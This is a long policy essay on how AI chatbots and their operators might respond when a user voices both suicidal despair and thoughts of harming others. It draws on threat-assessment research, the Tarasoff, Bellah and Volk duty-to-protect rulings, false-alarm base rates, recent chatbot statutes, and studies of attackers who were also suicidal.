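# How an AI assistant should respond when despair and violent ideation appear together

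## Despair and violent thoughts in one message

People can talk to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude at any hour, and some bring them personal troubles. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. Some users write about hurting other people. A conversation in which one user voices both despair and thoughts of seriously hurting others is a combined case.

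Take an invented message, with nothing before it in the chat:

> Nothing matters any more. I'm done, and I'd like some of them to go with me.

The assistant has to reply within seconds, and the company that runs it may later have to decide whether to tell anyone. Two professions each have experience with half of the problem. Suicide prevention relies mostly on privacy and support. Threat assessment is the practice of judging from a person's words, behaviour and circumstances whether they are moving towards an attack. It relies on gathering information, sometimes with the police. Whoever answers the sample message has to draw on both approaches, which are hard to combine.

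### What the writer may mean

If the message comes from a suicidal crisis, it is mainly about the writer's own death. "I'm done" can mean "I want to die", and "go with me" implies that the writer expects to die. The writer mentions the other people as the ones to blame, or perhaps only as company in death. The writer may then be in urgent danger while the danger to anyone else is slight.

Anger would produce the same words. Someone who lost a job that afternoon might type them and be embarrassed by evening. In *Threat Assessment in Schools*, a 2002 guide for American schools, Fein, Vossekuil and colleagues write that students make threats to get attention, vent anger or frustration, frighten other students, joke, and sometimes announce a real intent to attack. The *Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines Overview* calls a threat transient if there is no genuine intent to harm and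 substantive if it poses a continuing risk. It classes most student threats as transient. That finding may not fully carry over to chatbots, because several of the students' motives need an audience, and a user alone with an assistant has nobody to frighten or impress. The remaining motives are mostly anger, joking and real intent, and we can't infer how common each is among chatbot users from research on schools.

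The writer may also mean it, and "some of them" may be actual colleagues. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Threat Assessment and Threat Management (TATM)* (2023), a guide for American public safety staff, sorts threats into four kinds. A direct threat names an act and a target. A conditional threat promises violence unless someone gives in to a demand. An indirect threat leaves the plan and the victim vague, and a veiled threat strongly implies violence without stating it. The sample message contains no act, target, date or demand, so it is indirect or veiled, depending on how strongly one thinks "go with me" implies violence.

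Vagueness is poor evidence of safety, though. Fein and colleagues distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A person who is working towards an attack poses a threat, whatever they have said about it. In the study behind their guide, fewer than a fifth of the school shooters had threatened their target directly or conditionally beforehand.

The words could also be a line of dialogue, a song lyric or a bleak joke about the sales department. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fictional, historical, political and personal ways of talking about violence alongside dangerous ones. The earlier part of a conversation will often help to tell them apart. An hour of work on a screenplay makes fiction likely, but people also put real feelings into creative work. Fein and colleagues reproduce a student's poem about suicide and wanting to spill blood. It worried a teacher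 enough to recommend help, but the student received none and later killed two adults at school.

### Nihilism and hopelessness

"Nothing matters" is also the conclusion of some philosophical arguments, which a person can accept without being in despair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* defines nihilism as the view that none of us can have what would make a life meaningful. One argument for it is that only God or a soul could give life meaning, and neither exists. Another is that all talk of value assumes objective values, and there are none. David Benatar argues that what one person does in about 75 years on Earth hardly matters on a scale of billions of years and light-years. He denies only this cosmic kind of meaning, and allows that a life can have meaning from a personal or social standpoint.

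When a message combines despair with violent thoughts, "despair" means hopelessness, in the clinical sense, about one's own life, with or without a wish to die. A person who is hopeless in this sense expects little of themselves or the future and feels that no solution is within reach. *A unidimensional short form of the Beck Hopelessness Scale (BHS-7)* summarises psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that hopelessness leads depressed people to see suicide as a workable answer to problems they judge unsolvable. Later research has found hopelessness to be one of the most important risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

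An assistant can look at the scope of the claim. A nihilist believes that nothing matters for anyone at any time, while a hopeless person is talking about their own life, and often about how it has changed. In the sample message, the words "any more" suggest hopelessness, because a nihilist would say that nothing mattered last year either. But two words are weak evidence, and a person can be a nihilist and also feel despair, or can describe despair in philosophical terms. An easy way to find out is to ask what has changed.

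### Ideation, intent and planning

Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's own life. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* distinguishes passive ideation, a general wish to be dead, from active ideation, which ranges from general thoughts of killing oneself to specific thoughts with intent and a plan. A user who writes "I'm done" could be expressing either kind.

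*What makes a perinatal woman suicidal?* cites a study of 6,200 American adults in which people who had attempted suicide most often reported only passive suicidal thoughts. The study looked at past attempts, so it cannot show which kind of thought came just before an attempt. The finding is still reason enough for an assistant to stay careful when a user expresses passive suicidal thoughts but mentions no method.

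Thoughts of violence towards others also vary in severity. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) defines violent ideation as thoughts, daydreams or fantasies of killing, seriously hurting or humiliating another person. These fantasies are typically a response to a threat or humiliation, and among the young people studied in Zurich, they declined from the late teens to the early twenties. Violent thoughts are also common. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper on a scale for measuring violent ideation, cites an early study in which 68% of American undergraduates acknowledged at least one homicidal thought in their lives. The paper also distinguishes violent ideation from threats and plans.

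Intent is the resolve to act on a thought, and planning is working out whom, how and when. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, asked 5,726 school students in the Chinese province of Anhui about the previous six months. In that time, 9.9% had murderous thoughts, 2.8% made plans, 1.3% made preparations and 0.6% reported an attempt. The students answered yes or no on a questionnaire, and some may have used "attempt" loosely. Su and colleagues also surveyed them only once, so the figures don't show who moves from one step to the next. Still, most of the students who had thought about killing someone reported no plan.

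Threat assessors picture these steps as a path. Police Chief Magazine's *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent* describes Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston's version, in which a person moves from grievance to ideation, research and planning, preparation, a breach of the target's security, and finally the attack. In the sample message, the word "them" is some evidence of a grievance, and "I'd like", which expresses a wish, is some evidence of ideation. The message alone doesn't show whether the writer has gone further, so the assistant would have to ask a follow-up question to find out.

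### Why the two usual responses conflict

A counsellor who hears "I'm done" tries to keep the person talking. That takes trust, which depends on a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, ask threat assessors to adopt an "investigative, skeptical, inquisitive mindset". The assessor checks the person's statements against other evidence and looks into past behaviour under stress, recent losses, the surroundings and access to weapons. A counsellor who hears a confession of suicidal thoughts responds more gently, while Fein and colleagues treat anyone who has considered suicide or violence in times of great stress as a person of increased concern.

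The FBI's *See What, Tell Who?*, a leaflet for mental health providers, asks them to look for risk of both suicide and violence toward others. Almost half of the active shooters in the bureau's research had been suicidal before their attacks, and the leaflet suggests questions that lead from suicide to homicide. Providers can ask whether patients who think of wanting the pain to end also think about the people who caused it, and whether they want those people to suffer. The FBI also urges providers to share what they learn, where possible, with the team around the patient, which may include the police. It suggests they consider adding wording to their consent forms that allows them to raise concerns with a threat assessment team.

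The FBI supports sharing because early recognition leaves more options open, often without any criminal charge, and because a report can get a troubled person help. This argument is fair when the patient has signed the form, but a user of an AI assistant may have clicked through the terms of service and have no idea who could read the answer to a sympathetic question. If that question ends in a police visit, the user will probably stop answering such questions, and so may other people who hear about it. This loses both the information needed to assess the threat and the trust needed to counsel the person.

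### What the assistant can do and what the company can do

The assistant, meaning the program in the conversation, can ask what the user means, offer support, refuse to help with anything dangerous, and point to a crisis line or a friend. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to calm conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others, withhold harmful details, and guide the user towards support. The training also covers context, since a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after a message like the sample. Even professionals don't fully agree on what counts as a good reply. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations, OpenAI found that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

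The company that runs the assistant can use automated systems to flag a conversation for a closer look. Staff can then review it, ban the account, notify someone or call the police. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI says that trained staff read flagged conversations because automated systems may miss intent or nuance, and that it notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. It makes these referrals on its own initiative, not in response to a police request. In rare cases, OpenAI may also notify parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. It announced in the same statement that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

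The assistant can question the user, but in an ordinary chat only the company can phone anyone. OpenAI says its reviewers read conversations, but doesn't mention them questioning the user. So if the assistant answers the sample message with a refusal and a hotline number, and the user leaves, the reviewers have only the user's two sentences to judge.

The assistant and the company can see little beyond the text. They cannot see the writer's face or home or check for a weapon, and they know nothing of the person's medical or criminal history unless the user supplies it. By contrast, a counsellor in a room can notice a flat voice or shaking hands, and a school's team can ask the parents whether there is a gun in the house. OpenAI keeps short "safety summaries" from earlier chats for a limited time, which helps when signs of risk build up slowly, but these also depend on what the user chose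 to type.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

Decisions made on so little information will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm is treating a case as dangerous when no harm would have followed, and a miss is letting a case pass when harm does follow. Escalation means moving a case beyond the conversation, to a human reviewer, a chosen contact, emergency services or the police. The threshold is the level of apparent danger at which a rule requires escalation. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

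How many more depends on the base rate, which is how common something is in the whole population. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Attackers are also rare, while angry or despairing people are common, so a system that flagged every message resembling the sample would mostly flag people who were never going to hurt anyone else.

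Suicidal thoughts are far more common than attacks on other people, so without other information, the writer is much more likely to be at risk of suicide than to be about to attack someone. That is a good reason to begin with the despair, but not to ignore the violent thoughts, because several people can die if the assistant misses even one real threat.

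## The therapist's duty to protect, from Tarasoff to chatbot companies

Therapists have long had to decide when a patient's words justify telling someone else, and in most American states the law now guides that decision. The guidance goes back to a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California. The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) gives the facts as the victim's parents alleged them.

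In August of that year, Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. He told his therapist, the psychologist Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. Poddar didn't name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told two campus police officers, then wrote to the police chief asking for help confining him.

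Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter and ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and not to have Poddar detained. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after she returned, he went to her home and killed her.

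Moore had recognised the danger and called the police. But the officers judged Poddar by how he seemed at one meeting, and Tarasoff, who had the most reason to avoid him, knew nothing about the danger.

### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the campus police. The trial court dismissed the case because it found that the parents would have no claim even if their allegations were true. The state's supreme court therefore had to decide only whether the law allowed such a claim. No jury decided whether the therapists had been careless, because the two sides settled out of court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*.

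In the first of its two rulings in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must give a warning when they decide, or should decide, that one is essential to avert danger from a patient. This duty came mainly from the therapists' relationship with their patient, Poddar. The court added that the "bungled attempt" to confine him may have put him off further therapy and so made Tarasoff's position worse. An AI company could make a similar mistake by banning a user who has voiced violent thoughts and doing nothing else. The user may then be angrier than before, and the company may no longer be able to see their conversations.

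The court then reheard the case and replaced its first opinion. The 1976 ruling changed the duty to warn into a duty to protect. Therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or should determine by the standards of their profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim, tell someone likely to pass the warning on, call the police, or take other reasonable steps.

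The four judges in the majority started from the common-law rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it endangers. Courts make an exception when someone has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. Doctors, for example, already had to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. The majority decided that the therapists' relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty to protect Tarasoff, although they had no relationship with her. The campus police had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her, even though they knew about the threat and had detained Poddar.

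The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. The majority replied that it required only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a mistaken judgement is not in itself negligent. In any case, the parents alleged that these therapists had correctly predicted the killing. A warning would also harm a patient far less than confinement, and the majority considered some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings would save.

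The majority also worried about confidentiality. It accepted that patients in therapy often voice threats and carry out few of them, and that therapists should not routinely reveal what they hear. They should disclose a threat only when necessary to avert danger to others, and then as discreetly as they can. In those cases the majority put public safety first, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

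Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result but would have limited the duty to warn to cases where a therapist has actually predicted violence, as Moore had. Mosk wrote that holding therapists liable for violence they should have predicted but didn't would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance", because the profession has no reliable standard for such predictions. He also doubted that the therapists should have had to do more than notify the police.

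Justice William Clark, joined by one colleague, dissented outright. Clark argued that a duty to warn would damage treatment because some people would stay away from therapy, others would hold back their worst thoughts, and patients whose therapists reported them would lose the trust that makes treatment work. He reasoned that few patients ever become violent but a huge number make threats, so the duty would harm the treatment of many patients who were never dangerous, and some of these would become violent for lack of good treatment. He therefore expected the duty to increase violence overall and to lead nervous therapists to lock up more harmless patients. He cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act.

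### How the states divided

California's legislature wrote the duty into statute in 1985. A 2013 amendment changed it from a duty to "warn and protect" to a duty to "protect", which a therapist can satisfy by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened victim and the police. The legal scholar Anat Lior gives this history in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) and counts 29 states where the duty to warn or protect is mandatory. Another 17 have a permissive rule, under which therapists may disclose a threat but don't have to, and four have recognised no duty.

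These totals hide large differences in what triggers the duty. *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) compared state laws by which professionals they covered, how serious the threat had to be, how clearly the patient had to identify the victim, and whom the therapist had to tell. Arizona required an explicit threat of imminent serious harm to a clearly identifiable victim, from a patient with the apparent intent and ability to carry it out. Connecticut let psychologists break confidence if they believed in good faith that the patient or other people were at risk of imminent injury. Connecticut's wording is better suited to patients who may be both suicidal and violent, because the psychologist can disclose without first deciding which danger is more likely.

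A permissive rule may be no easier on therapists than a mandatory one. In *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010) analysed 70 appeal cases from 1985 to 2006 and found only six verdicts against clinicians. Clinicians seemed safest in states whose statutes required a warning, probably because a mandatory statute defines when they have done enough, while a permissive one leaves that for a court to decide after someone has died. AI companies that set their own thresholds for calling the police are in much the same position as therapists under a permissive rule.

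Even a detailed statute leaves some cases unclear. GoodTherapy's *Tarasoff v. Regents* describes a California patient who in 2001 told his father that he would kill his ex-girlfriend's new partner. The father told the therapist, who advised taking the son to hospital. The hospital released him after a day, and the next day he shot the partner dead and then killed himself. The victim's parents sued, and in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) a California appeal court held that a threat passed on by a close relative can trigger the duty just as if the patient had told the therapist directly.

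### Suicide in Bellah, both dangers in Volk

Tarasoff was about danger to someone else. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents asked the California Court of Appeal to apply the same duty to suicide. Their daughter, Tammy Bellah, had died of an overdose in April 1973 while they were living in New Jersey. Her psychiatrist had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and recorded this in his notes. Her parents argued that he should have taken steps to prevent her death and should have told them how serious her condition was.

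The court agreed with the parents on the first point. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide owes the patient a duty of care, and a trial would have to settle what precautions good practice required. But the court refused to add a duty to tell the parents. It noted that Tarasoff required therapists to keep confidences unless disclosure was necessary "to avert danger to others", and that requiring therapists to reveal patients' suicidal thoughts could inhibit treatment. CAMFT, the professional association of California's marriage and family therapists, explains that the court worried disclosure could break the relationship between therapist and client and so increase the risk of suicide. The parents lost because they had sued too late.

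The Washington Supreme Court decided *Volk v. DeMeerleer* in 2016. The patient, Jan DeMeerleer, had bipolar disorder and a history of both suicidal and homicidal thoughts. The psychiatrist Howard Ashby treated him as an outpatient for nine years. Early in his treatment, DeMeerleer wrote that he had "no use for others". During his divorce in 2003 he again had thoughts of suicide and killing, but assured Ashby he would not act on them. In 2005 he took two loaded guns to the place where someone had vandalised his truck and waited for the culprits to come back. His family removed his guns, and his mother told Ashby that his thoughts had moved from suicide to homicide.

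At his last appointment, in April 2010, DeMeerleer said that he sometimes had intrusive suicidal thoughts but wouldn't act on them. Ashby wrote that this was "not a real clinical problem" for now, planned to monitor it, and continued the medication. In July DeMeerleer's former fiancée ended their relationship for good. Within two days he killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another of her sons, and then killed himself. He had never named any of them to Ashby as a possible target.

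Ashby argued that he owed no duty without an actual threat against an identifiable person. Mondaq's *Washington Supreme Court issues decision in case involving liability* reports that the court ruled against him six to three. The majority held that a mental health professional must take reasonable care to protect a patient's foreseeable victims, even if the patient has not named them. It rejected the narrower rule in California, where later rulings had required a "readily identifiable" victim. The court sent the case back for trial because a jury had to decide whether DeMeerleer's victims were foreseeable.

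The expert evidence in *Volk* bears on what an assistant should ask. James Knoll, a forensic psychiatrist who testified for the victims' side, said that suicidal patients often reveal homicidal thoughts when someone asks further questions. He thought that Ashby had relied too much on what DeMeerleer volunteered, and that a proper suicide assessment might have revealed the threat to the family. Nobody can know what DeMeerleer would have answered in April, three months before the final break-up. But Knoll's criticism was that a professional who hears about suicidal thoughts, and knows of earlier homicidal ones, should ask about both, whether or not a murder can be predicted.

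Doctors objected strongly to the ruling. The American Medical Association's *Patient-psychiatrist confidentiality hampered in liability ruling* stresses that Ashby's notes from the last visit recorded only suicidal thoughts and no threat to anyone else. Schlicher, a doctor and lawyer writing about the case, doubts that federal health privacy rules would even have allowed Ashby to warn anyone. This is a good objection to a duty to disclose, but the Washington court also had in mind closer monitoring, family involvement and better treatment. The dissenting justice, Charles Wiggins, argued that alerting the authorities does little good without a clear target or an imminent threat, and that nobody should have a duty to control a person they have no power to control.

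If a therapist heard the sample message, "I'm done, and I'd like some of them to go with me," *Bellah* would require proper care for the danger of suicide but would not require telling the patient's family. *Volk* would also require the therapist to consider the people meant by "them", although the message names nobody. Under California's rule, the therapist would be unsure whether there was a duty to protect them until it was clearer who they were. Poddar never named Tarasoff either, but Moore could tell whom he meant. A patient who mentioned "the other three on my shift" would make the victims identifiable in the same way, so the answer to one follow-up question could decide whether the therapist had a duty to protect anyone under the California rule.

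### The Canadian test

The Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar conflict in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man charged with aggravated sexual assault told a psychiatrist that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside. His lawyer had hired the psychiatrist to help with the defence, so lawyer-client privilege covered the interview. Canadian courts protect that privilege more strongly than almost any other confidence. The psychiatrist asked the courts for permission to disclose the danger.

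The court allowed the disclosure and named three factors to consider. There must be a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the risk must be of serious bodily harm or death, and the danger must be imminent. The victims don't have to be identified individually, since prostitutes in one part of one city were a specific enough group. To count as imminent, the threat must create a sense of urgency, even if the attack might be some time away. A detailed plan makes both the clarity and the urgency easier to establish. Even when disclosure is justified, it should reveal no more than the danger requires.

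*Smith v. Jones* permits disclosure but does not by itself require it. The sample message alone would probably fail the test, because it identifies no group and gives no sign of a plan or time. It would come much closer to passing if the writer added a workplace and a day. Reviewers at a company could also apply the three factors more easily than a question such as "is this person dangerous?", because they can look for each factor in the text.

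### Did the duty to warn increase killings?

Clark's prediction that a duty to warn would increase violence went untested for decades. The economist Griffin Edwards tested it using differences in when states adopted their laws and what form those laws took. Edwards coded each state's law in each year as mandatory, discretionary or absent. In the data, from 1981 to 2003, 46% of state-years had a mandatory law and 18% had a discretionary one.

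The analysis used a fixed-effects model. This gives every state its own constant, which absorbs lasting differences such as Louisiana having more homicides than Vermont. Leaving out the other control variables, the model has the form

ln(homicide rate) = state constant + β × mandatory law + other factors + error

where "mandatory law" is 1 in years when a state has such a law and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β therefore measures how a state's homicide rate changes once it has the law, compared with what the model expects without it. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that mandatory laws increased homicide rates by 5%, or about 0.4 per 100,000 people. The suggested explanation is close to Clark's: people who know that a therapist may report them avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts.

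If this result is right, a duty meant to save lives causes hundreds of additional deaths a year across the country. There are several reasons to doubt it. The study measured laws and deaths but not what happened in between, so it cannot show that anyone avoided treatment. States may also pass these laws after a notorious killing or when violence is already rising. Homicide rose and then fell sharply in the United States over these years, for reasons criminologists still dispute. If the model doesn't fully account for that pattern, its estimate of the laws' effect could include changes that the laws didn't cause.

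The size of the estimate is also a problem. Edwards cites a British figure that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, the laws could raise all homicides by 5% only by causing extra killings equal to half the number such patients already commit. An effect that large seems unlikely, especially since some patients have never heard of the laws.

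Direct evidence about therapy is mixed. In one survey that Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists have a motive to exaggerate because the laws make them liable. The Washington majority in *Volk* cited research finding that disclosure had "a minimal or positive effect" on relations between therapists and patients. On involuntary commitment, Edwards cites a paper in which psychologists became more likely to commit patients, while the majority quotes another paper by the same research group in which commitments did not increase.

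Suicide may be a better test for the combined case. *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws, and no effect among adults. The method has many of the same weaknesses, and it is not obvious why only teenagers would react. Still, the result suggests that rules about violence may also deter people who are a danger only to themselves from speaking up. The evidence is too weak to show that a duty to warn kills more people than it saves, but it gives companies a reason to keep any reporting rule narrow and to measure whether users stop disclosing suicidal thoughts after the rule takes effect.

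### Could the duty apply to an AI company?

Lawyers have already tried to extend the Tarasoff reasoning beyond therapy. According to the Los Angeles Times, California's attorney general relied on the decision in a 1985 advisory opinion that structural engineers must warn the public about buildings that could collapse. AI companies are a harder case because they have to judge what a stranger will choose to do, whereas an engineer can inspect the building.

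Lior argues for such a duty in an April 2026 article. A company may learn from a conversation that a user is a serious danger to someone. A therapist in that position has to break a strong duty of confidentiality to give a warning. American AI companies have much weaker duties of confidentiality, so Lior thinks it should be easier to justify requiring them to act. If a company had flagged and reviewed a user's conversation and that user then killed someone, a court could ask the usual negligence question of whether the company knew enough to act and took reasonable care. It would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or find a defect in software that nobody fully understands.

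Lior would also consider applying the duty to suicide, possibly with an emergency contact whom adult users name in advance. The article's main examples are the Tumbler Ridge shooting and *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over a user's suicide. OpenAI had suspended the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the shooting. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab, is more tentative. In the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), he wonders whether a therapist's duty to warn would be appropriate where "someone is substituting chat for a therapist."

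Lior's argument is weakest on the special relationship that the duty requires. The campus police in *Tarasoff* knew about Poddar's threat but had no duty to warn, because they had no such relationship with him. Courts have also been reluctant to treat every counsellor like a therapist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, a young man killed himself after talking to pastors about his troubles. The California Supreme Court held in 1988 that such non-therapist counsellors had no legal duty to prevent his suicide. An AI company could argue that its assistant is closer to the pastors than to Moore.

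*Volk* offers some support for the opposing view. The Washington court looked for a relationship that was "definite, established, and continuing", which might describe a user who has confided in the same assistant every night for a year, but probably not somebody who opens a new account and types the sample message. Wiggins warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to teammates, partners and other relationships that involve influence without control. Applying it to chatbots would extend it much further than any of those.

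Clark's objection was about how patients behave when they expect someone to report them. Users may behave the same way whatever privacy law applies, even though an American AI company breaks fewer rules than a therapist by disclosing a threat.

### Four objections and what can be said in reply

Lior raises several difficulties with the proposal, the most basic being that trained clinicians are poor at predicting violence, and content reviewers usually aren't clinicians. The 1976 court required only the normal skill of the profession, but conversation reviewers have no established profession or standard to compare them with. A court would have to invent a standard or borrow one from threat assessment. In a second article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) recommends a narrower duty that would begin only when a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed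 the case. This resembles Mosk's rule because it holds a company responsible for a danger it has recognised, not for every danger it should have spotted.

Scale makes the prediction problem worse. A therapist has dozens of patients, while a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that 100 people out of 100 million users are preparing an attack. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users will produce about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each real case it catches. If human reviewers clear 99% of the false alarms and miss none of the real attackers, 1,000 false alarms remain, or about 11 for each real case. These numbers are invented, and they overstate how accurate reviewers would be. Human review is necessary, but it won't be enough to make most reports correct.

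The 1976 majority accepted unnecessary warnings partly because it thought they would do a patient little harm. That is most likely to be true when the therapist can quietly warn one person. An AI company usually doesn't know who the potential victim is, so it would more often have to call the police, and an unnecessary police visit can do much more harm than an unnecessary phone call. The duty would cause far fewer police visits if steps short of a report could count as reasonable care, such as restricting an account, having a trained person talk to the user, or contacting someone the user has chosen.

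Poddar's therapists could work out whom he wanted to kill, but much violent talk online has no target. Lior notes that some courts have asked only whether harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer connection to a particular victim. The law could require companies to act only when a user identifies a person or group, as *Smith v. Jones* suggests. This would miss some real attackers, including those who are careful about what they type, but it would also spare many people who write that they hate everyone. That seems the better tradeoff for conversations with an AI assistant, as long as the assistant asks who is in danger instead of waiting to be told.

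The last objection is that a duty based on knowledge rewards ignorance, since a company that never scans conversations would have nothing to report and perhaps no liability. Lior replies that courts would probably refuse to excuse wilful blindness now that the dangers are well known. This is reasonable but hard to combine with the narrow duty. If the duty begins only after human review, a company can avoid it by employing fewer reviewers, which a court might not treat as wilful blindness. The "should have determined" standard that Mosk rejected would close this gap but bring back the problem of prediction. A regulator could instead require a minimum level of monitoring and apply the narrow duty to whatever the monitoring finds. But that would subject everyone else to more surveillance, and Lior worries about what governments might do with the information.

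### What the chatbot statutes require

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on suicide. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol on its website. From July 2027, it must also report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying any users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

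New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. It defines an AI companion more narrowly than California's law does, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

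Neither statute specifies what an operator must do when a user threatens someone else, and neither requires it to contact anyone but the user. If a companion chatbot received the sample message, its operator could comply with the crisis provisions of both by showing a hotline number. This is consistent with *Bellah*, which required care for a suicidal patient but not a warning to the family. Showing the number doesn't address the people the writer would like to take with them, and unlike Knoll's standard for psychiatrists, the statutes don't require any questions about those people.

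Congress has not filled the gap. At the end of November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reported that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to create a duty of care covering foreseeable harm to minors who use chatbots. That duty still wouldn't establish when a company must protect the people a user threatens.

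Courts have mostly considered whether a company is liable for what its chatbot said, not whether it has a therapist's duty to protect. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) describes an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a federal judge rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output. The ruling makes it easier to sue over a chatbot that encourages a suicide, but it doesn't help the family of someone killed by a user if the chatbot responded well and the company read the conversation and told nobody. In her May article, Lior still called the rules on what AI companies owe the public "deeply unclear" and cited no ruling that gives them a therapist's duty. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and bills in Canada may create such a duty.

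## Attackers who were also suicidal, and how threats are assessed

A duty to protect only helps if somebody can tell which threats are serious. Much of what threat assessors know about this comes from researchers who used police files, diaries and interviews to reconstruct the months before past attacks. Many of the attackers had been suicidal, and many had told someone what they meant to do.

### Suicidal thoughts and leakage before attacks

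The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examined 41 attacks on American schools between 2008 and 2017, each by one current or recent student. Of the 35 attackers with enough background information to analyse, 21 (60%) had had suicidal thoughts. The agency's earlier Safe School Initiative (2002), the basis for the guide by Fein and colleagues, studied 41 attackers between 1974 and 2000 and found that 78% had shown suicidal thoughts or gestures. The two studies used different definitions and records, so the share may not have fallen.

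Suicide was part of the motive for 17 of the 41 attackers in the 2019 study, but the main motive for only three and the sole motive for one. Thirty-four wanted revenge for a grievance, most often against classmates. One 15-year-old girl texted a friend that she wanted to kill herself because of the pain another girl was causing her. The next morning she texted a second friend that she was going to shoot someone and go to jail, and she then killed a classmate. Her first text reads as a suicidal crisis, but it also mentions the girl she blamed, and the FBI's leaflet for therapists recommends asking about the person a patient blames.

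Threat assessors call it leakage when someone tells a third party, before an attack, that they intend to do harm. In the 2019 study, 27 of the 35 attackers (77%) leaked their intent or threatened the target, 19 of them within two days of the attack and 13 within the last hour. In 23 cases, at least one such statement or other threatening behaviour received no response. Some classmates thought the attacker was joking. Others believed they had calmed the attacker down, a mistake an AI assistant could easily make when a user types "thanks, I feel better" and closes the app.

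The main evidence on adults comes from an FBI report, *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), which examined police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Thirty of the shooters (48%) had thought about or attempted suicide, which is presumably the "almost half" in the leaflet. Five had shown no sign of it, and the files didn't settle the question for the other 28, so the true share in this sample could be anywhere from 48% to 92%.

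The sample may also contain too many suicidal attackers. The FBI picked these 63 cases out of 160 because their files held enough background, and these cases ended in the shooter's suicide more often than the other 97. Thirty-five of the 63 shooters (56%) leaked an intent to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18. No bystander reported the leakage to the police.

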